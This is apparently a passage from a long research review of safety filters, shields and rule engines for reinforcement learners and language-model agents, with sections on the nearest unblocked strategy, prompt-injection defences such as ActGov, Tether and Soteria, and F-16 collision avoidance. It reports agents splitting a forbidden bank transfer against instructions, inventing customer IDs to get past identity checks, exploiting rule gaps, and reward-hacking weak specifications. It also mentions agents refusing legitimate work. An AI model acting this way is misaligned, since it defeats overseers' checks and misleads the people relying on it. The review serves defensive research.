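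A third rule could require every room to stay above 5 °C. But if each room needs 1.6 kW to stay that warm on the coldest nights, ten rooms need 16 kW, and no setting satisfies both rules. The filter would have to make the controller warm the building in advance. None of the three rules protects medicine that a tenant must keep below 25 °C.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

The first heater filter failed because it checked each request separately. Agents that act through software tools can run into the same problem. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted by itself but the total was limited. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60, which was no clear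 difference. With a guard that kept a running total, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

That guard enforced the same limit that the test measured, so its perfect score shows only that the rule works once somebody has written it. Without a guard, the first model exceeded the limit, while a second model could have done so but never did.

*SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures how often harm comes from a series of actions that each look plausible. It reports such harm in an average of 21.0% of runs, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% across models.

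An agent can also split a forbidden action into steps that are each permitted. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) describe a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. When they asked an agent to move $2,000, it made two transfers of $1,000, although its written instructions prohibited splitting. The software did not block larger transfers in that test, so the agent was not reacting to a filter. When the software did block them, the agent requested the full $2,000 and failed. The example shows how easily an agent can find the split plan, but not that blocking pushes an agent towards it.

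Other omitted harms can be detected only by comparing runs, as with the two programs that read an applicant's salary. Pandey and colleagues consider a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant leaks the reason if it offers one slot when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and a different slot when it is a confidential interview. When nine language models judged the assistant's steps one at a time, eight approved every step, and the ninth blocked steps only slightly more often than in harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine detected the leak in all 30 tests. Engineers can also prevent the leak by giving the assistant only a list of free and busy times.

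### The nearest unblocked strategy

Adding a rule after each failure may never stop new failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives a general reason in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose a search chooses plan X because X scores highest, and people forbid X without changing how the search scores plans. The highest-scoring remaining plan is likely to resemble X, because it scores well for the same reasons, and to differ just enough to escape the ban.

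Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes able to consider more options, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers forbid this, it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on their list. When they forbid it to administer any such drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin. After some of these bans the AI goes back to harmless behaviour until its options expand again, so good behaviour after a ban is weak evidence that the ban covers the harm.

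The argument has three preconditions:

1. The agent searches for ways to reach a goal, so a plan similar to the forbidden one may reach it too.
2. The domain is too rich for people to describe every relevant alternative. Tic-tac-toe is not, because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works like the centre.
3. People have not given the agent a complete definition of what they value. A chess program needs no list of bad moves, because its programmers can define a win exactly.

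An early case involved Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. It used warships as fuel tenders, so damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow these exchanges. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

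### Where the argument is weaker

An agent will replace a forbidden plan with a similar one only if it still gains from doing so. If the heating controller lost a lot of reward for frozen pipes, it would have no reason to look for new ways to freeze them. The similar plan must also be allowed and physically possible. The warehouse robot in the hall could only go forward or back, so when a shield blocked "forward", it had nothing similar to try. The argument is strongest for agents with many possible actions and a reward that omits something people care about.

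Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that designing a system to "maximise X, but not by these methods" looks hopeless, so people are unlikely to build advanced systems that way. They disagreed mainly about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano's reply is less reassuring about reinforcement learning behind a filter, because the learner does maximise its reward over whatever the filter allows.

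### The closest experiments

There appears to be no published experiment in which a learner behind a verified shield met its formal specification but caused a harm the specification omitted. The usual tests would be unlikely to reveal such a harm. For instance, Pranger and Könighofer compare shielded and unshielded agents in small grids with lava or a pursuer. They report the agents' rewards and violations of the specified rule, so a harm that affected neither would go unnoticed.

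The nearest result comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), which trained a language model to write verified programs. The training used Dafny, a programming language whose software checks mathematically whether a program meets its specification. A program that passed earned the full reward of 1. During training, the average reward on separate test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

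Tan then read some of the programs. The specification for one task, a packing problem, required only that the answer be zero or more, and the model's program always returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the required answer, and the program simply called it. Both programs met their specifications, so Dafny correctly accepted them. Tan examined only five tasks at each stage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from such programs. In a new run without the tasks whose specifications were weak or gave away the answer, the average reward peaked at 0.247, although the remaining tasks were also harder. The programs harmed nobody, and Dafny supplied the reward instead of blocking actions. But the learner did exploit the difference between a specification and its purpose, even though the checker made no mistakes.

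This difference can grow if the proposer also writes the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that verification then certifies whatever the model stated, and cites studies in which models weakened their specifications.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with a clear victim but no learning. Two robots share a six-cell maze, and each must keep returning to two particular corners. The first robot's specification requires it to keep reaching its own corners if the second robot keeps reaching its corners. A standard tool computed a controller that moves the first robot into one of the second robot's corners and leaves it there forever. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, so the "if" part is false and the first robot satisfies its specification without reaching its own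 corners again. Majumdar and colleagues report that such tools regularly produce controllers like this. Their solution also requires that the second robot always be able to reach its corners.

Exceptions to a rule can create a similar loophole. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) discusses a video game in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns points, so a learner can raise its score by seeking out orange ghosts. Engineers could restrict the exception to ghosts that approach Pac-Man, but then Pac-Man could earn the same points by waiting in a ghost's path.

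### Learning a general rule from past patches

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents", has suggested that an agent could learn what its past patches have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner patches it with a ban on breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and each leads to another ban. A person who read the list of bans would conclude that the robot should not break vases at all. Armstrong hoped that enough varied patches might let an agent infer bans that nobody had given it, even one on imprisoning children.

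This assumes that the next harm has something in common with the earlier ones. A learner has little reason to infer from the heater rules about a cable and some pipes that it should protect a tenant's medicine. It also assumes that the learner finds the rule people meant, though other rules may fit the same examples. For instance, a robot might learn to avoid breaking vases only while someone is watching. Yudkowsky doubts that any practical number of examples would be enough, because human values are so complex. Unless people formalize the inferred rule and verify a filter for it, the result is a learned filter without a guarantee.

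Recent experiments with coding agents are more encouraging about familiar kinds of failure. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) condensed 461 recorded failures into 15 general rules, such as one against weakening a failing test unless the task requires it. They ran 100 new tasks three times with the rules and three times without. The rules reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised the share completed successfully from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the new tasks came from the same collection as the old ones, and the agent sometimes refused legitimate work. The agent could also ignore the rules, since they were only instructions.

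*AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes or refines a rule after each incident. Over three rounds, incidents with a simulated robot fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. The rounds repeated the same tasks, so the drop shows that the rules prevented known incidents from recurring but provides little evidence about whether they prevent new kinds of harm.

Patches can cause new failures, as a developer reports in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) after recording 118 failures of coding agents, mostly over six weeks. Out-of-date documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 and kept causing problems throughout.

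### Lists of permitted actions

A list of forbidden actions allows everything nobody thought of, while a list of permitted actions blocks it. Yudkowsky therefore recommends that advanced agents choose only from approved kinds of strategy. Mistakes in a permitted list are also easier to notice. If engineers leave out a harmless action, users will probably complain, but a gap in a forbidden list can stay hidden until it causes harm.

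The drawback is that the agent cannot use a good plan that nobody listed. This drawback may be small for an agent with a narrow job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested strict rules, enforced by ordinary software, on language-model agents with specialised tasks. Without enforcement, the agents broke these rules in 20% to 78% of runs. Enforcement prevented every such violation, and the agents remained at least as useful on average. The rules covered harms that people had already identified, so the test measured how restriction affects usefulness but not how well it protects against unforeseen harms.

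A list of permitted actions also has to describe them at the right level. "Set heater 4 to 2 kW" belongs on any reasonable list of heater commands, but setting all ten heaters to 2 kW overloads the 15 kW supply. Engineers could list settings for the whole building instead. If each heater can run at 0, 1 or 2 kW, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and 891 of them exceed 15 kW. A computer can remove those 891, but it cannot find the ones that freeze the pipes unless somebody adds the pipes to the specification. The engineers might therefore permit only twenty combinations that they have tried for a whole winter, and accept that some rooms will be less comfortable.

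### Limits on totals and side effects

A filter can limit a total, such as power used, money spent or data disclosed, if it has a reliable record of earlier actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which others. In their example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a report, and the request to send that report to the auditor then looks harmless.

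The monitor reduced unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the monitor in place. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of those steps. When records were incomplete and the monitor blocked every action it lacked the evidence to judge, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless runs.

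People still have to decide what to add up and over what period. A limit of $1,000 a day allows an agent to spend $365,000 in a year.

A limit on side effects restricts change itself and is meant to prevent harms that nobody has named. For example, the heater filter could keep every room's temperature within the range recorded over previous winters. If those winters were harmless, this might protect both the pipes and the medicine without mentioning either. It would also block useful changes, such as heating a storeroom that has become a bedroom. The filter can't treat inaction as the safe choice either, because the pipes freeze if every heater is off. The extra requirement in the maze is a narrower limit of this kind, which protects only the second robot's ability to reach its corners.

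### Human review of new proposals

A filter can also pass familiar proposals and send unfamiliar ones to a person. Hossain and colleagues tested how well people judge an agent's requests by asking 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen.

| Information on the screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time (s) |
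|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, user's restrictions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

More information helped, but even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The difference in harmful approvals between the last two screens may be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people made 7 wrong approvals out of 30 with each of those two screens.

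Review also takes time. If a filter flagged 1,000 new proposals a day, a person who spent 33 seconds on each would need more than nine hours. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may approve requests out of habit when harmful ones are rare. Their study could not test this because half of its requests were harmful. The volunteers with the two fuller screens could compare each request with a written restriction. A reviewer looking for a harm that nobody has written down cannot do that, and would have to know, for example, that one of the tenants keeps medicine in a heated room.

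## Does the split work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools that send email, change files or run commands. Each call has a name and a list of inputs, so a filter can inspect it before it runs. In the usual 2026 design, the language model is the proposer and ordinary software is the executor. A filter between them turns each proposal into a small formal record and checks it against a set of rules.

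### From a proposal to an executed call

Suppose a user asks an agent to upload a status report to a supplier's website. The agent first reads a web page about the supplier, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the report to a different site. Security researchers call this an *indirect prompt injection*, because the attacker reaches the agent through material it reads during the task. Each upload that the agent proposes goes through four steps:

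1. The model proposes a call, consisting of the tool "upload", the file and the destination.
2. A program turns the call and its context into a record with a fixed set of fields.
3. A rule engine compares the record with the rules and allows or denies the call.
4. If the engine allows it, ordinary software uploads the file and returns the result to the model.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, built a filter of this type. With fields like theirs, the records for the two possible uploads would look like this:

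| Field | Upload the user wanted | Upload the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task permit this tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Where did the destination come from? | User's request | Web page |
| Does it match the intended destination? | Yes | No |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Both calls use a permitted tool, so the decision depends on where the destination came from. In ActGov, ordinary code fills in the fields it can compute directly, such as whether the task permits the tool. A language model fills in the fields that require understanding text, including where an input came from, and it must choose each value from a fixed list. ActGov is therefore partly a learned filter, although its rule engine is not learned.

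A language model also drafts the rules, using descriptions of the tools, harmless tasks and past attacks. Before anyone uses the rules, a program called a solver searches all possible records for one that the rules allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules. If none exists, the rules are proven to enforce the requirement for every possible record. The proof doesn't establish that a record is accurate. If the model wrongly marks the attacker's address as part of the user's request, the engine will allow the upload even though the proof is correct.

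### Checking one call at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of office-style tasks with prompt injections. AgentDyn is harder for filters because the agent often must take a legitimate destination from the same outside material that contains the attack. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of four models tested. "Completed" refers to tasks without an attack.

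| Defence | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 3.9% | 79.6% | 6.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

Progent restricts each task to certain tools and inputs, and DRIFT checks the agent's behaviour when it departs from its expected course. CaMeL strictly separates trusted from untrusted data, while ACE requires an abstract plan before the agent chooses specific tools. CaMeL and ACE stopped every attack in the table but also kept agents from doing most or all of their work. Across the four models, ActGov kept successful attacks at or below 0.7% and reduced task completion by 0 to 17 percentage points.

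The comparison gives ActGov an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues developed its rules on half of the attack cases in each collection and tested all the defences on the other half. People also reviewed the rules. When the researchers used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks instead of 60%. When they used the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. The rules failed safely on unfamiliar work, but someone would have to develop new ones before the agent could do most of that work.

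### Rules that remember earlier events

Checking where the destination came from is not always enough. Suppose the agent uploads the harmless report, later copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and then proposes to upload it again. Both uploads use the same tool, file name and destination, so the filter needs a record of what happened to the file in between to treat them differently.

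*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a filter that gives every file a confidentiality label. In a simplified version with two labels, the report starts as "public" and the inventory as "sensitive". Copying a file also copies its label, so the report becomes sensitive when the agent copies the inventory into it. A rule allows only public files to be uploaded, so the first upload passes and the second is blocked. Copying the inventory through several temporary files doesn't change this, because each copy keeps the label.

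The agent has a label too. When it reads a sensitive file, its label becomes sensitive, and so does the label of anything it writes afterwards. This is cautious, since what it writes may be unrelated to what it read.

Tether is designed for agents that type commands into a computer, where the text of a proposed command may not show what it will do. The effects of a command that runs a script, for example, depend on what is in the script. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic. From these records it infers simple actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the rules allow the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

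The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The test policy had 24 rules with many exceptions, which made it hard to see what they achieved together. Sistla and colleagues therefore proved that the rules imply seven broader statements, or *invariants*, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs use induction, as in the Simplex architecture, so they cover action sequences of any length.

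The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model judges each command. They replayed recorded runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks, some of which included a hidden harmful task.

| Filter | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
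| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts and sometimes allowed connections that the written rules prohibited. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files. Another 17 involved reading confidential files, often because the agent had searched a whole disk and opened every file on it.

The perfect score excludes runs with background processes or database operations, which Tether can block but not analyse. The team also used benchmark runs to refine the rules, so performance on new tasks may be worse. Because the runs were recordings, the agents could not respond to a block, so the test did not measure how many tasks they would have completed with Tether in place.

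A smaller test used a live agent instructed to get past the filter. The first version of Tether let 40% of attacks through because of gaps in the software that infers actions, not errors in the proofs. For example, the software did not account for hard links, which give one file two names. After the team fixed these gaps, no attack succeeded in ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each. The inference software still has no proof and has been checked only with tests like this one and automatically generated tests.

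### Checking a plan before it runs

A filter that checks proposals as they arrive may catch a problem too late. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a complete plan, which software checks before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a small program whose steps can branch. For example, a plan to cancel an airline reservation might look up the booking, calculate its age, and cancel it only if it was made within the last 24 hours.

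Each tool has a *contract*, consisting of a precondition that must hold before the call and a postcondition that should hold after it. The software works through the plan and builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything that could be true at step s. It then checks three things:

- *Valid calls.* If a branch with condition g calls a tool with precondition P, then Σ(s) and g together must imply P.
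- *Progress.* At every step with branches g₁, …, gₙ, Σ(s) must imply that at least one of these conditions is true, so the plan cannot get stuck.
- *Policy.* Every possible path through the plan must satisfy the rules.

Under one airline rule, a plan may cancel a reservation only after an earlier call has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. The plan above contains no such call, so the checker, Dafny, rejects it. The model receives a description of the error and can revise the plan up to eight times. It can also use ready-made plans for standard procedures, which the software has already checked. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed with these, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

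Checking the whole plan also helps enforce rules that require a later step. Under one of Soteria's rules, an agent that writes a file must then read it back. The checker can reject a plan that omits the read, while a filter that checks one call at a time has no basis for blocking the write.

The model may still depart from a verified plan, and some plans never pass all the checks, so a monitor compares every call with the rules while the agent works. If the model tries to cancel the reservation without the required check, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The model also sees the remaining steps of the plan, so it can run the missing check and try again. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan, which would block even a harmless lookup of a second reservation.

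He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks, of which 43 came from Toolathlon, a collection of long office and computing jobs, and the rest were airline and retail customer service. They compared it with no filter, a filter in which a language model judges each call (NeMo Guardrails), and two rule-based monitors (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives averages over the four models.

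| Tasks | Completed without a filter, including violations | Success with the best alternative for each model | Success with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 55.5% | 43.0% | 70.0% |
| Retail | 39.3% | 34.2% | 56.8% |
| Toolathlon | 18.0% | 5.2% | 14.0% |

Soteria succeeded in 46.9% of cases and the best alternatives in 27.5%, with the three groups of tasks weighted equally. Soteria had no rule violations, but the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations.

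Part of the gain in success arises because a task counts as a failure if the agent completes it but breaks a rule, and Soteria prevents such failures. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria also increased the total number of tasks completed, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks. Without a filter, this model often collected all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human instead of acting. A plan that named the next action largely solved this problem. On Toolathlon, however, Soteria reduced the same model's completion rate from 30.2% to 18.6%.

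To see which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plan with verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Ready-made plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

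Verifying the plan made little difference by itself because the model did not always follow the plan. The monitor produced the largest improvement and removed the violations. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer chances to revise each plan, Soteria succeeded in 50.8% of airline tasks and AgentSpec, which uses a monitor alone, in 48.0%. That difference could be due to chance, but AgentSpec still allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run of 50 tasks.

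### Turning a policy into rules

These proofs start from formal rules, but companies write their policies in ordinary language. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules, and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each group of tasks and produced 98 rules. Later, while checking their results, He and colleagues still found errors and missing rules.

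Some problems remain in the published list. The airline's policy grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formal rules require that the flight was cancelled or delayed and that the amount is $100 or $50 per passenger, but not that the amount matches the cause. An agent could therefore pay a family of four $400 for a delay, instead of $200, without breaking a rule. Another rule requires every command that deletes database records to contain the word WHERE, which normally limits the deletion to certain records. A command with the condition "WHERE 1 = 1" satisfies this rule but deletes every record, because the condition is always true.

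In a run without a filter, an agent found a workaround that the formal rules don't cover. It upgraded a customer to business class so that the reservation would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues note that the airline's policy does not permit this. But none of the 24 airline rules forbids it, so Soteria's monitor would apparently allow the same workaround if the agent also made the required check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

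How often a model makes such mistakes depends on the model and the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a test in which models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o wrote valid code in 96.1% of cases, but the code had the right meaning in only 24.8%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current models, but it shows that a translation can pass every check of its form and still be wrong.

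A newer model did much better on a different task. In *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote formal conditions for what each step of an agent workflow needs and should produce. The researchers checked 1,460 of these conditions by hand and found 36 errors, or about 2.5%. Correcting them did not change which workflows passed verification. However, 34 of the 36 conditions were too permissive, and the other two were too weak. In a security policy, errors like these would let some violations go undetected.

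Tether's invariants can expose some translation errors, because the proof fails if the rules allow something that an invariant forbids. People can also check seven broad invariants more easily than 24 detailed rules. But they still have to write the invariants correctly, and a harm that both the rules and the invariants omit will go unnoticed.

### What the formal record leaves out

Even correct rules can only use what the record contains. A Tether label shows that a file may contain confidential data, but not what the text means. An agent that inserts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit produces the same record as one that repairs the code. According to Sistla and colleagues, in 28.2% of runs in one of their collections and 22.1% in the other, recognising what the agent was doing would require reading the content. They suggest that a language model could classify such content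 before the rules apply, but the guarantee would then depend on the model's accuracy.

Lean4Agent has the same problem when it checks what an agent has done. Lean can evaluate some conditions directly, such as whether a step produced data in the right format. For others, the system uses an outside program, for example to test whether a web address works. Some conditions are described only in ordinary language, and a language model has to judge whether the agent has met them.

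A further limit of the proof that Lean4Agent produces before a run is that it does not show that any particular run will succeed or be safe. It shows that the steps fit together, for instance that no step relies on information that an earlier one failed to provide, but it assumes that the model can correctly carry out any step that has everything it needs. Verification is still useful. On a set of hard programming problems, agents solved an average of 58.3% with three workflows that passed verification and 43.5% with three that failed.

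### The cost in completed tasks

When a filter blocks a call, the agent may find a permitted way to finish the task, give up, or try another forbidden route. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often made up customer ID numbers to get past the identity check. They did this during the task, without any training against the filter, so a proposer can start probing a filter as soon as it encounters one.

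The study calls this loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax". It used only two models, both fairly small, and the survey rates the certainty of the result as "Very Low". Soteria's tests suggest that the loss can be much smaller. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec changed the task completion rate by at most two percentage points for three of the four models and raised it from 48% to 60% for the fourth. However, AgentSpec did not block every violation, so these results don't show how many completed tasks would be lost if every violation were blocked.

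The effect of blocking on task completion also depends on what the agent receives after a block. Dantas and colleagues report that a system called Agent-C responds to a forbidden call by making the model generate a permitted one. With GPT-5, this raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria's remaining plan has a similar purpose. Neither result shows that a permitted alternative will always exist.

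Soteria can also cost more to run. With Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 without a filter to $0.80, because the model wrote a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough for each task, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Longer plans and more agents

According to the survey, which searched for studies up to late May 2026, systems that verify plans handle 5 to 30 actions. The number of possible situations can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and none of the surveyed studies verified plans for realistic programming tasks with hundreds of actions. One system checked workflows of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, but only because engineers had fixed the steps in advance, whereas most agents decide what to do as they go along. Soteria's ready-made plans reduce the problem by letting the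 checker treat a whole procedure as one step, but its plans cannot contain loops.

Rules for individual actions avoid much of this difficulty. Tether's proofs cover runs of any length because they show that each permitted action preserves the invariants, without listing the possible runs. The drawback is that Tether cannot check whether the agent will ever finish its task, which a verified plan is meant to help with.

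Several agents working together are harder to verify because the checker may have to consider every combination of their states. Ten agents with 20 possible states each have about 10 trillion (20¹⁰) combinations. Dantas and colleagues found only two studies that verified systems of several agents, and both treated the whole system as a single machine instead of modelling agents that act at the same time.

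### How this differs from controlling a machine

In some ways, software agents are easier to filter than cars or drones. Their calls are discrete, so the filter can inspect each one before it takes effect and keep an exact log. Tether can also run a command on copied files, observe its effects and discard them, whereas a car cannot undo a manoeuvre.

The main difficulty is predicting the effects of a tool call. The braking program uses laws of motion that engineers can test by measuring the car. There is no comparable model of what follows from an email or a cancelled reservation. A tool's contract might guarantee that the reservation will be marked "cancelled", but it doesn't cover later effects, such as a customer missing a wedding.

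A software agent may also have no equivalent of braking. Refusing a call is usually safe at the start of a task but may not be halfway through. Suppose a customer wants to change flights, and the agent cancels the old reservation before booking the new one. One of Soteria's rules prevents gift-card payments that exceed the card's balance. If the card doesn't cover the new fare, the monitor blocks the booking and the customer has no flight. The agent has obeyed every rule, and its plan could also have passed the progress check, because a plan may end in a state marked "cannot proceed".

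In control engineering terms, the cancellation moved the agent out of the recoverable set. Engineers could add a rule that the agent must confirm the balance and find an available seat before it cancels anything. This would prevent the payment problem, but another customer could still take the last seat between the check and the booking. To prevent that, the airline would have to provide a tool that reserves the new seat before releasing the old one, or one that makes both changes in a single step.

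## What do systems in real use show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and benchmarks. Engineers have also used filters in fighter jets, data centres and office buildings, some of them for years. Records from these systems are good evidence of how a filter performs under ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a proposer that had learned to exploit it.

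### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

The US Air Force has used the F-16's automatic pull-up system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which an undamaged aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

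Auto GCAS works like a Simplex system with a human pilot as the proposer. The software uses the aircraft's position, performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict the path an automatic recovery would take. According to Edwards AFB, an Air Force test base in California, the autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot can override it.

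Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second. If it takes one second to roll upright, it loses about 140 metres in that time. Pulling out of a dive of angle θ at constant speed v and a load of n g then costs

(v² / g) × ln[(n − cos θ) / (n − 1)] metres,

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a 5 g pull this is about 290 metres, so the recovery must begin at least 430 metres above the ground.

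Starting a second earlier would add 140 metres of margin, but it would interrupt pilots who were about to pull up by themselves. Pilots initially resisted the system because they feared losing control and getting nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. The designers kept needless interventions rare by making the system wait until the last moment, but any error in the map, the position or the predicted recovery reduces the remaining clearance.

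Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated, so the lower one may be older. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, as Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports.

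A count of saves leaves out the times the system failed when a pilot needed it, so the development tests are better evidence of its failure rate. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is probably below 0.18%, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. But a system that failed once in every 1,000 dives would still have had a 19% chance of passing every test.

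That failure rate would be excellent for human pilots, who do not want to hit the ground and rarely come close to it. But because the F-16 record comes from such pilots, it is weak evidence about a learner whose training rewards it for finding dives that the system misjudges.

### Machine-learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test experimental flight controllers. Machine-learned controllers began flying it in late 2022 and flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the controllers had learned to dogfight on their own in "billions" of simulations.

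According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, engineers had proven the filter in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for these flights. The filter monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

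The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The learned controllers may still have exceeded their limits, because an automatic trip could have acted before the pilots did. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a neural network flying in formation, describes plans for similar layers, combining a filter against collisions with the aircraft's own safety trips and a human ready to take over.

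The fixed filter made it easier to change the controllers. According to Edwards AFB, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The aircraft later came within 2,000 feet of each other in the dogfights. But in 21 flights, the controllers had little chance to find gaps in the real aircraft's protection by trial and error.

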